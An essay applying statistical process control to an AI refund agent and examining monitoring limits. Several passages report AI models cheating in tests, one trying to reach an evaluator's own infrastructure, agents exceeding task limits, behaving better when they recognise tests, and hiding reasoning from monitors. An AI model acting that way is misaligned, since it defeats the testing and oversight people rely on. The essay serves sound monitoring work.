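NIST accepts the approximation for 25 or more observations but generally recommends at least 100 for a capability study, as do Steiner and colleagues. After 100 days with the same results, the interval would be 1.06 to 1.44, which still includes 1.33. The whole interval would fall below 1.33 only after roughly 540 days, and few agents keep one configuration that long. For the whole interval to be above 1.33 after 30 days, as passing requires, the estimate would have to be about 1.81 or higher. But at 2,000 conversations a day and an average of 8%, chance variation alone limits the true index to about 1.65, so a good agent could pass only by luck.

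The lab would do better to write its actual requirement into the envelope, for example that no more than one day in 100 may fall outside 5% to 12%. The data support the conclusion that the agent meets this requirement, since even an index of 0.91 implies only one day in 300. That conclusion assumes the daily values are normally distributed. Without that assumption, 30 days with no breach rule out only breach rates above 9.5%, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of going 30 days without one.

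### Counting rare failures

Cpk is unsuitable for tracking unauthorized refunds because an audited conversation either contains one or doesn't. A tablet maker can measure how close tablets are to a specification limit and detect a problem before any fail, but the refund audit provides no such measurement.

The lab could still calculate Cpk from the daily failure rate. Suppose the agent's true rate is 0.05%, half the limit. With 200 audits a day, about nine days in ten show no failures, and a day with one failure shows a rate of 0.5%, five times the limit. The standard deviation of the daily rate is 0.158 percentage points, so Cpk is (0.1 − 0.05) / (3 × 0.158), or about 0.1. That is very poor by factory standards, even though the agent is well within its limit. The same agent would reach a Cpk of 1.33 if the lab audited about 32,000 conversations a day, so the index depends mostly on how many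 audits the lab does.

A better method is to count failures and work out which true rates the count rules out. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So about 3,000 audits without a failure put the 95% upper bound at the limit, which takes 15 days at 200 audits a day. The calculation assumes that the audits are a random sample, that failures are independent and that the graders make no mistakes.

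If a lab used the factory's 1.33 to set how rare failures should be, it could not check within a year that its agent met the standard. With a single limit, an index of 1.33 leaves about 32 failures per million, which is about 30 times stricter than 1 in 1,000. (NIST's table gives 64 per million because it counts both tails.) To support a rate that low, the lab would need about 95,000 audits without a failure, which would take 475 days at 200 a day.

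A rule that demands zero failures has a different drawback, which is that it rejects most good agents. At a true rate of 0.05%, the chance of getting through 3,000 audits without a failure is only 22%. Allowing some failures in a larger sample makes the test fairer, with the same 95% standard of proof:

| Failures allowed | Audits needed | Days at 200 a day | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
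|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 24 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 39 | 46% |
| 6 | 11,840 | 59 | 62% |

The lab has to choose a row in advance. If it checked the count every evening and stopped the first day the result looked good enough, it would pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

### Charts that detect a change

A count over 30 days can hide a change on day 20. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for online monitoring to catch changes after release. The usual tools are three kinds of control chart, which differ in how much past data they use. Suppose the agent's escalation rate rises from 8% to 9% and stays there.

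A *Shewhart chart* compares each day separately with the limits of 5.6% and 10.4%. When the average is 9%, only about 4% of days exceed 10.4%, so the chart takes 25 days on average to react. If nothing has changed, each day has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, which is about once in 370 days. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1 divided by that probability if each day's false-alarm risk stays the same whatever happened before. If days influence one another, the guaranteed minimum falls to about half that, or 186 days. This matters for an agent whose Mondays resemble one another or whose bad days cluster.

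An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart, which Roberts introduced in 1959 according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, blends each new result with the past. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) gives the formula as

new average = λ × today's result + (1 − λ) × old average.

With λ = 0.2, the average varies a third as much as the daily rate, so the three-standard-deviation limits narrow to 7.2% and 8.8%. If the daily rate were exactly 9% every day, the average would rise from 8% to 8.2% on the first day and pass 8.8% on the eighth. These limits are too wide for the first few days, when the average has hardly had time to vary. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives exact limits for pass/fail data that hold from the first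 sample.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of small excesses. Each day the lab adds the rate minus 8.4%, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches 4 points. If the rate is exactly 9% every day, the total grows by 0.6 points a day and sets off the alarm on day seven. With normal variation around 9%, the alarm also takes about seven days on average, according to an approximation by Siegmund that *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity. If the lab also runs a matching chart for decreases, it should expect a false alarm about every 470 days. Here the CUSUM reacts more than three times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, another statistics manual, recommends CUSUM charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and a one-point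 rise is 1.25 standard deviations. For a sudden jump to 15%, a Shewhart chart would work just as well, since it would almost certainly react the same day.

### A CUSUM for unauthorized refunds

The CUSUM can also track pass/fail results. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes its use on hospital patients, where a failure is a bad outcome within a set number of days. The lab wants to know whether the rate of unauthorized refunds has doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. After each audit, it adds a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability at the 0.1% rate and its probability at the 0.05% rate. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) defines the chart in this form.

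- A failure adds ln(0.001 / 0.0005) = 0.693.
- A clean audit subtracts 0.0005, because ln(0.999 / 0.9995) = −0.0005004.

The lab raises an alarm when the total reaches 4, which takes at least six failures. The total never goes below zero, and about 1,385 clean audits cancel one failure.

If the rate does double, the total rises on average by

D = 0.001 × 0.6931 − 0.999 × 0.0005004 = 0.000193

per audit. The standard approximation for the average number of audits before an alarm is (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / D, where h is the threshold. With h = 4, this is 3.018 / 0.000193, or about 15,600 audits. At 200 a day, the lab waits 78 days. By then the agent has made about 156 unauthorized refunds, twice as many as it would have made at the old rate.

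Each failure makes the total jump by 0.693, and the last jump usually takes it past 4. The approximation ignores this overshoot because it treats the total as if it moved smoothly and stopped exactly at 4. Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed the pass/fail CUSUM in 1999, used a corrected approximation to design their charts. Adding a third of a jump to the threshold accounts for most of the overshoot and raises the figure to about 16,800 audits, or 84 days.

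A threshold of 4 is very cautious. If the rate stays at 0.05%, the corresponding formula, (eʰ − h − 1) divided by the average fall per audit, 0.0001536, gives one false alarm in 323,000 audits, or more than four years. The general guarantee in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), that the average wait exceeds eʰ, is too loose to be useful here, because e⁴ is only 55 audits. With a threshold of 2, the same approximations give an alarm 29 days after the rate doubles and a false alarm every 143 days. For a retailer that loses money on each unauthorized refund, a warning seven weeks earlier is probably worth two or three unnecessary investigations a year.

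The lab could instead use a simpler Shewhart chart and investigate any day with two or more failures in its 200 audits. That rule would give a false alarm about every 215 days and take 57 days to detect a doubling of the failure rate. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would take about 36 days. This agrees with Reynolds and Stoumbos, who found the pass/fail CUSUM substantially faster than grouping items into samples. Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, also calls it the quickest chart for detecting small increases in the fraction defective.

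In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues recommend starting the total halfway to the threshold, so that the chart reacts sooner to a fault present from the start. They report that DuPont used such head starts in more than 100,000 charts a day. For the refund agent, starting at 2 with a threshold of 4 cuts the wait from 78 days to about 49, but brings a 12% chance of an early false alarm when nothing is wrong. That risk seems acceptable just after a model update, when a fault is most likely. Large faults show up quickly with or without a head start. If an update raised the rate from 0.05% to 1%, the chart would react within about four days.

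All these figures are based on a normal rate of 0.05%, but the lab can only estimate that rate. If people found three unauthorized refunds in 6,000 audits over the 30 days, the estimate would be 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.15%. The chart's total tends to climb whenever the true rate is above about 0.072%, so an agent that had always run at 0.08%, within its limit, would eventually set off the alarm without having changed. An agent whose rate doubled from 0.03% to 0.06% would seldom set it off. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) develops an alternative chart for cases where the normal rate is unknown. A simpler remedy is to base the chart's good and bad rates on what the retailer can accept, and to treat an alarm as evidence that the rate is too high, whether or not it has risen.

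### When software does the grading

The lab could shorten all these waits by having an AI model grade every conversation instead of paying people to read 200. Suppose the grader catches 80% of unauthorized refunds and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other conversations. On a typical day, with one unauthorized refund in 2,000 conversations, it raises about 11 flags, of which 10 are false. If the true rate of unauthorized refunds doubles, the share of all conversations that are flagged rises from 0.54% to 0.58%.

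A lab that knew the grader's error rates exactly could correct for them by subtracting 0.5% from the flagged share and dividing by 0.795, the difference between the two flagging rates. But if the false-flag rate were really 0.55%, the corrected figure would be off by 0.06 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate itself. Having people check every flag works much better, because it removes the false flags and, at 11 flags a day, takes far less work than 200 audits. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 then detects a doubling in the rate of confirmed failures, from 0.04% to 0.08%, in about 10 days instead of 78.

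The chart still leaves out violations that the grader misses. If an update doubled the true rate to 0.1% and changed the agent's mistakes so that the grader caught only 40% of them, confirmed failures would stay at 0.04% and the chart would not show the increase. People therefore must keep auditing some conversations that the grader did not flag. They can also plant conversations with known violations and count how many the grader catches. Suppose people confirmed 24 of the grader's flags in 60,000 conversations. The 95% upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures would be 0.056%, so the true rate would be within 0.1% as long as the grader caught at least 56% of violations. Planted cases could show within a few days whether it does, if they resemble the real ones.

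The rules that define success may be wrong too. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents overstep their authority during multi-step tasks. Human reviewers checked 20 of its test cases, chosen at random, and judged the success criteria valid in 70% of them. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A lab should also estimate its baseline from live conversations, because this benchmark's failure rates are a poor guide to failure rates with ordinary customers. An automated filter admitted a test case only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, at a place designed to tempt it.

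### Many charts and one average

Two attributes are too few for a real agent. If the lab tracked ten attributes for each of eight types of case, it would have 80 charts. If each were a Shewhart chart that gave one false alarm every 370 days on average, the lab would get a false alarm about every five days, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The lab could widen the limits from 3 standard deviations to about 4.15, which would give one false alarm in 370 days from all 80 charts together. But the average wait to detect the rise in escalations from 8% to 9% would then grow from 25 days to about 530. Chang and Ghafariasl describe charts that follow several attributes jointly and use the relationships among them. These improve detection but are hard to set up when there are many attributes. Nguyen and Wang offer a procedure that identifies which attribute has moved, and in which direction,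 while limiting the overall risk of wrongly flagging one. For most labs, it is probably enough to give each of the few most important attributes its own sensitive chart and pool the rest.

Splitting 200 daily audits evenly across eight types of case also leaves 25 a day for each type, so collecting 3,000 clean audits of any one type would take 120 days. The lab could audit the riskiest types more heavily, provided it weights the results when it calculates an overall rate.

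Managers will ask for a single score to summarize so many results, but averaging the capability indices can hide a failing attribute. Four attributes with indices of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.4 average 1.45, above the required 1.33, even though the last one breaks its limit about one day in nine. If that attribute measures false statements to customers, a very steady tone of voice does not compensate for it. Baudin prefers to measure capability by yield, the probability that a unit is good in every respect, partly because a car's transmission case can have 2,250 critical dimensions, too many for a list of separate indices to serve as a summary.

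Neither yield nor a capability index measures harm. An index measures distance from a limit in standard deviations, which are the same whether a failure costs the customer $5 or exposes where she lives. The envelope accounts for harm by setting separate limits, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) likewise proposes that companies group their tests of a model by risk and set a threshold for each group. The lab needs no chart for disclosures of another customer's data, which the envelope forbids outright, because one confirmed case is enough to call a review.

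### The renewal decision

At the end of the 30 days, the lab has this record:

| Evidence | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate, control chart | No alarms, runs or trends | The rate is stable |
| Escalation rate, Cpk | 1.25 (0.91 to 1.59) | Breaches of 5% to 12% are rare; whether the index reaches 1.33 is unknown |
| Unauthorized refunds | 3 in 6,000 audits | Best estimate 0.05%; 95% upper bound 0.13% |
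| CUSUM, threshold 4 | No alarm | No large, sustained rise; a recent doubling could have gone unnoticed |
| Disclosures of customer data | None found | No immediate review |

The escalation rate is good enough to renew. Unauthorized refunds are harder to decide. Three failures in 6,000 audits is half of what the limit allows, but it doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below the limit. If the approval stands until somebody revokes it, the agent keeps its full authority. If the approval lapses by default, the lab cannot renew the whole envelope.

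Under the stricter rule, the sensible decision is to let the agent continue with less authority. For the next 30 days, the agent issues refunds up to $50 by itself and prepares larger ones for an employee to approve. The graders assess the refunds the agent proposed, including those the employee stopped, so the count still reflects the agent's own errors. The lab restores the $100 cap if the 60-day total is no more than six unauthorized refunds in 12,000 audits, which would bring the upper bound to at most 0.099%. An agent with a true rate of 0.05% that already has three failures has a 65% chance of meeting that condition. Because the lab checks the count twice, an agent exactly at the limit would have a 5.5% chance of passing at least one check, slightly above the intended 5%.

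Meanwhile, the lab tests an AI grader on planted violations, which could give the lab an answer before the 60 days end. It also lowers the CUSUM threshold from 4 to 2. An alarm, a confirmed disclosure or a change of model moves the review earlier. The named reviewer signs the decision and records the three failures, the 0.13% bound and the reason for the lower cap.

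## Which assumptions of process control fail for open-ended agents

The calculations for the refund agent assumed that its work stays much the same, that its results are comparable from day to day, and that testing it does not change how it acts. A tablet maker can usually rely on similar assumptions. All three can fail for an agent with broad tasks, many tools and a memory, though how badly depends partly on its design.

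### Eight assumptions behind established tests

The most systematic list of such assumptions comes from military research. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

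| Assumption | How agents strain it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behavior into classes and test a sample of each | The agent composes new actions, and similar requests can lead to different sequences of steps |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses what to look up while it runs |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Operators, or the agent itself, can add tools and helper agents later |
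| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behavior without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass one another free-form text that no specification covers |
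| A human operator can supervise | The operator has less time to step in and a poorer picture of what the agent is doing |

Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why test results support the claim once the system is in use. Agents mainly weaken the argument, because test results can look just as good as before even when the reason for applying them to the deployed system no longer holds.

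In one of their invented scenarios, an agent proposes how to reassign military units. It suggests moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main force goes into action, moving the unit that protects it. A tester who sorts actions by type classifies both as reassignments and checks only one.

In another scenario, an agent tracks ships at sea across changes of watch and stores its own guesses alongside the observations. Its behavior changes with what it has stored, but its software version doesn't, so a rule requiring new tests after a declared change never applies. The refund agent would have the same problem if it kept notes on past cases. Because memory is part of an agent's configuration, the configuration would change up to 2,000 times a day, too often to review each change.

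Richard and colleagues cite an experiment as evidence against the assumption that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. An attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3% of such requests.

They think testers can still support narrower claims. A tester can show that an agent performs acceptably in one defined role, much as makers of self-driving cars declare the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. Testers can also grade the agent's sequence of steps as well as the result, measure how much its behavior varies between identical runs, and have software check its most consequential actions against written rules before those actions take effect. Some evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field an agent continues after deployment.

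Richard and colleagues infer the strain on these assumptions from descriptions of agents and test methods, and they tested no agents. They read only public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. Their scenarios involve systems far more open than the refund agent, which has a fixed set of tools and no helper agents. For an agent like that, the assumptions about fixed connections and about parts and wholes hold fairly well. A lab can often keep an assumption true by building a more limited agent.

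### Specifying good output in advance

A laboratory can check each item in a tablet's one-page specification, but no comparable list covers everything an agent might do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once gave a model a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A list of possible failures written before the exercise would probably have omitted this one.

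For actions, a list of what the agent may do is therefore safer than a list of what it may not do, because it also excludes actions nobody foresaw. The lab can add rules about the order of actions. If the refund agent pays a customer before verifying their identity, the final record may look perfect, but software can search every log for a payment that precedes an identity check. Such rules are easier to write when each class of task has its own envelope, since the lab can require that a returned item has reached the warehouse without applying that condition to parcels that never arrived.

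Rules of this kind cannot establish whether a reply misled a customer. Labs increasingly use AI graders for such questions, but Richard and colleagues review reasons for caution. Rewording a grading rubric without changing its meaning can change the verdicts. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that such graders suit exploration and triage better than certification. A lab might reduce the influence of the agent's written reasoning by showing the grader the actions and records without the agent's explanation of them.

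### A changing mix of work

A plant that makes one tablet all year has a stable mix of work by design, while the refund agent's mix depends on what its customers want that month. In this invented example, the agent makes far more unauthorized refunds on disputed deliveries than on ordinary returns, so its overall error rate can change substantially with the mix of requests, even if the agent itself stays the same.

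| Period | Ordinary returns | Disputed deliveries | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 95% of cases, 0.03% wrong | 5% of cases, 0.4% wrong | 0.049% |
| September, more disputes | 80% of cases, 0.03% wrong | 20% of cases, 0.4% wrong | 0.104% |
| September, fewer disputes and a worse agent | 97.5% of cases, 0.03% wrong | 2.5% of cases, 0.8% wrong | 0.049% |

In the second row, the agent exceeds its 0.1% limit, although it handles each kind of case exactly as it did in March. In the third row, it has become twice as bad at disputes, but the overall rate does not show this decline.

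Real differences between tasks can be larger than these. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming environments that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. The model cheated in close to 0% of attempts in almost every environment but often in two, so its average of about 10% describes hardly any of the environments. An update can also improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor and requests about tracking and surveillance worse.

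The lab can deal with a shifting mix by sampling each class of case separately and giving each its own limit, although rarer classes then take longer to assess. It can also recalculate September's overall rate using March's proportions, which separates changes in the agent from changes in the mix. In the example, this gives 0.049% for the second row and 0.069% for the third. New kinds of case won't fit an existing class, so the lab also needs a category for everything else. It should treat growth in that category as a revalidation trigger, even if nobody has found an error in it.

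### Comparing one run with another

A control chart assumes that successive results come from the same process under the same conditions. A lab's first comparison, between tests before release and conduct afterwards, often violates this assumption. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The results therefore probably overstate the deployed system's risk of misuse. The tests also did not measure the system customers use, so they can't show whether its safeguards block legitimate work.

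An agent can also change while its instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model differs from earlier ones in several ways and includes sections on approvals and instructions written for earlier models.

Ordinary variation between runs can also be mistaken for a real difference. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. A lab can avoid this error by first running the same tasks many times with the model, instructions, tools and starting memory held fixed. The spread of those results shows how large a difference must be to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

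For agents that accumulate memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as approved, and periodically giving it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If a live refund agent starts making more errors but the twin handles the same messages well, the accumulated memory is the likely cause. If the twin does equally badly, the cases have probably become harder. A change in how the provider serves the model would also affect both copies, so the lab should also rerun a fixed set of old cases and compare the answers with stored results.

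### When the agent recognizes a test

A tablet dissolves the same way whether or not a chemist is watching, but an agent may act differently if it concludes that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behavior, and researchers measure recognition and behavior change separately.

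*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to score it. Of the 746 transcripts, 333 came from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real transcript, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

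The mix problem affects this measurement too. The real transcripts came from several models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most lifelike, so a pool with many of them can change the ranking. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by putting each group of transcripts on a common scale.

Other methods look for evaluation awareness without asking the model about it. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35%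 for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little detail about how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

Counts based on what models write are often much lower. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning texts under every condition. Such counts miss awareness that a model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a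 safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness was measured.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a recent experiment, peralice added a line to the start of a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced how often Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models covertly misbehaved less when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% in compliance rates between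 test and non-test settings. It also cites a 2026 study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behavior.

A simple model shows what a clean result is worth. Let r be the share of tests that the agent recognizes, p its violation rate when it does not recognize a test, and q its rate when it does. The tests then show a rate of

rq + (1 − r)p,

while the lab wants to know p, assuming that the agent takes real work to be real. In the worst case q is zero, and only the unrecognized tests carry any information. Without awareness, 3,000 clean tests put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at about 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognized 43% of them, the bound would rise to 1.75 in 1,000. If it recognized 90%, the bound would be 1 in 100. The error can also run the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it concludes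 that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Test results can therefore still be informative when a model is aware of being tested, but the lab has to know r and the difference between p and q to say how informative they are. It can estimate the difference by running the same task with and without a cue that marks it as a test, as peralice did. But removing every cue is harder than adding one, so the version without the added cue may still look like a test to the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it takes a prompt for a test. The marker nearly disappeared when a line in the prompt said that the scenario was not an evaluation. A line saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can also be tested.

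Tests built from real conversations look more natural. In one method, the lab removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write its own. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier model's style still affected how test-like the transcript looked, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

The 200 daily audits of the refund agent mostly avoid the problem. People grade those conversations after they end, so the agent cannot tell an audited conversation from the other 1,800. But the lab cannot wait for customers to create every rare and dangerous situation, so it has to stage some. Staged temptations are probably among the easiest tests for the agent to recognize.

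### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another model, can read it. For the refund agent, the payment log shows that a customer received $80. The reasoning may show whether the agent misread the policy or paid despite noting that the customer did not qualify. These two errors call for different corrections. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) recommends using this evidence but warns that it may be fragile.

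*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published for AISI in December 2026, supports this warning. It reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, earlier models working without written reasoning could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved ones that take about 40 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better able to control what their written reasoning contains when a tester asks them to, but it gives no figure for how often they would do so in ordinary use.

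OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the decline will continue. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and some later training makes them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

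A factory's scale stays accurate when the tablets improve, but an upgrade that makes an agent better at its job may also make the lab's monitor less accurate. The monitor's measured accuracy should therefore have an expiry condition, as the agent's test results do. When the model changes, the lab should repeat the check with planted violations. If the monitor catches fewer than before, the reviewer should give more weight to records of what the agent did and less to the agent's explanations, and may have to reduce the agent's permissions.

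### When one failure can cost more than all the others

A bad batch of medicine can kill people, but its maker knows how many packs left the factory and where most of them went. An agent's task does not limit the harm the agent can do in the same way. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September.

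Counting failures works badly when a few can be enormous. Suppose unauthorized refunds average $80 and happen in 0.05% of conversations, which costs the retailer 4 cents per conversation. Now suppose the agent can also write to the whole customer database, and once in a million conversations it does $5 million of damage there. That adds an average of $5 per conversation, 125 times as much. But in a month of 60,000 conversations, there is a 94% chance that no such damage occurs and the control charts show no sign of the risk.

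The lab cannot solve this problem by measurement in any reasonable time, but it can remove access the agent doesn't need. The refund agent needs to read one customer's order, but it doesn't need write access to every customer's. Even with a cap of $100 per order, an agent that wrongly paid the maximum in each of its 2,000 conversations would lose $200,000 in a day. A daily limit of, say, $10,000 on total refunds would stop the losses early, whatever their cause. It is much harder to limit agents that do research or write software on the open internet while keeping them useful.

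### Holding output before release

Drug makers keep a finished batch in storage until the quality unit releases it, so a failed test can stop the whole batch. An agent's output usually takes effect immediately. The lab can restore some of the delay based on how hard each action is to undo. Looking up an order needs no delay, but a payment such as a refund can wait until evening, which matters little to the customer because card refunds take days anyway. During the wait, software can compare the day's refunds and detect, for example, that forty customers used the same unusual sentence. An employee should approve any action that nobody can reverse, such as deleting an account.

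Messages to customers are especially hard to review in time, because customers expect an answer within seconds and a false promise does harm as soon as they read it. An automated check before sending may catch some false statements, such as a claim that a refund went through when the payment log has no record of it.

Human approval can also become a formality. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when an agent becomes more reliable and when the approver stops paying attention, so a 99% rate could result from either. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. The lab could also slip a few bad proposals into the queue and count how many the employee stops. If the employee approves most of them, the hold offers little protection, and the reviewer should not rely on it when deciding whether to renew the agent's authority.

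### What software allows that a batch does not

An agent is in several ways far easier to study than a production line. No manufacturer can make exactly the same batch twice, but a lab can give the same agent thousands of identical inputs, restore its memory to the same starting point each time and log every action it takes. The lab can also change one sentence in the instructions and see the effect. If an update goes wrong, the lab can often return every copy of the agent to the previous version within minutes, while a drug maker has to trace and recall packs.

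Replaying the same cases also yields more information from the same number of tests. Suppose the lab runs 3,000 past conversations through the old and new versions of the refund agent. The old version makes 3 unauthorized refunds and the new one makes 11. If the versions were equally good and had been tested on separate samples, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But on the shared cases, both versions failed on 2, only the new one failed on 9, and only the old one failed on 1. A nine-to-one split or a more uneven one has only about a 2% probability if the versions are equally good.

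These advantages address much of the worry about comparing runs and some of the worry about specification, because a lab can search its complete logs for a failure that nobody had thought of until recently. They help less with awareness, since a replayed conversation is still a test. They also depend on the new agent behaving somewhat like the old one. Richard and colleagues note that a replay is faithful only to the recorded interactions. If the new version asks the customer a question that the old one never asked, the record contains no answer, and the lab must invent one or end the comparison there.

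## How drug and device regulators handle AI that changes

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices decide how they will evaluate an update before they build it. Under a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan together with the device. European drug regulators have been more cautious. Their draft rules for AI in drug factories would keep models that learn during use, and all generative AI, out of critical decisions.

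### Approving changes in advance

A device maker must generally return to the FDA when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can easily meet the second condition, so a company that retrains twice a year might need two new submissions a year. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the company make changes the agency has already reviewed without new submissions, much as ICH Q12 does for drug makers.

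The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current version (August 2025) keeps. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this version also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that makers set boundaries for them.

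The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks before it has any results and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a change misses a pass mark, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded the wrong test files, but it also gives the maker a reason to look for excuses. Each repeated test gives a bad update another chance to pass.

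The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests address those risks.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity, the share of real cases the device detects, to be one percentage point lower after an update. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the original too would stop the decline at 89%. A lab that approves a long series of small prompt edits needs the same safeguard.

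### A plan for a bedside alarm

The FDA's worked examples are all hypothetical. In one, software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's.

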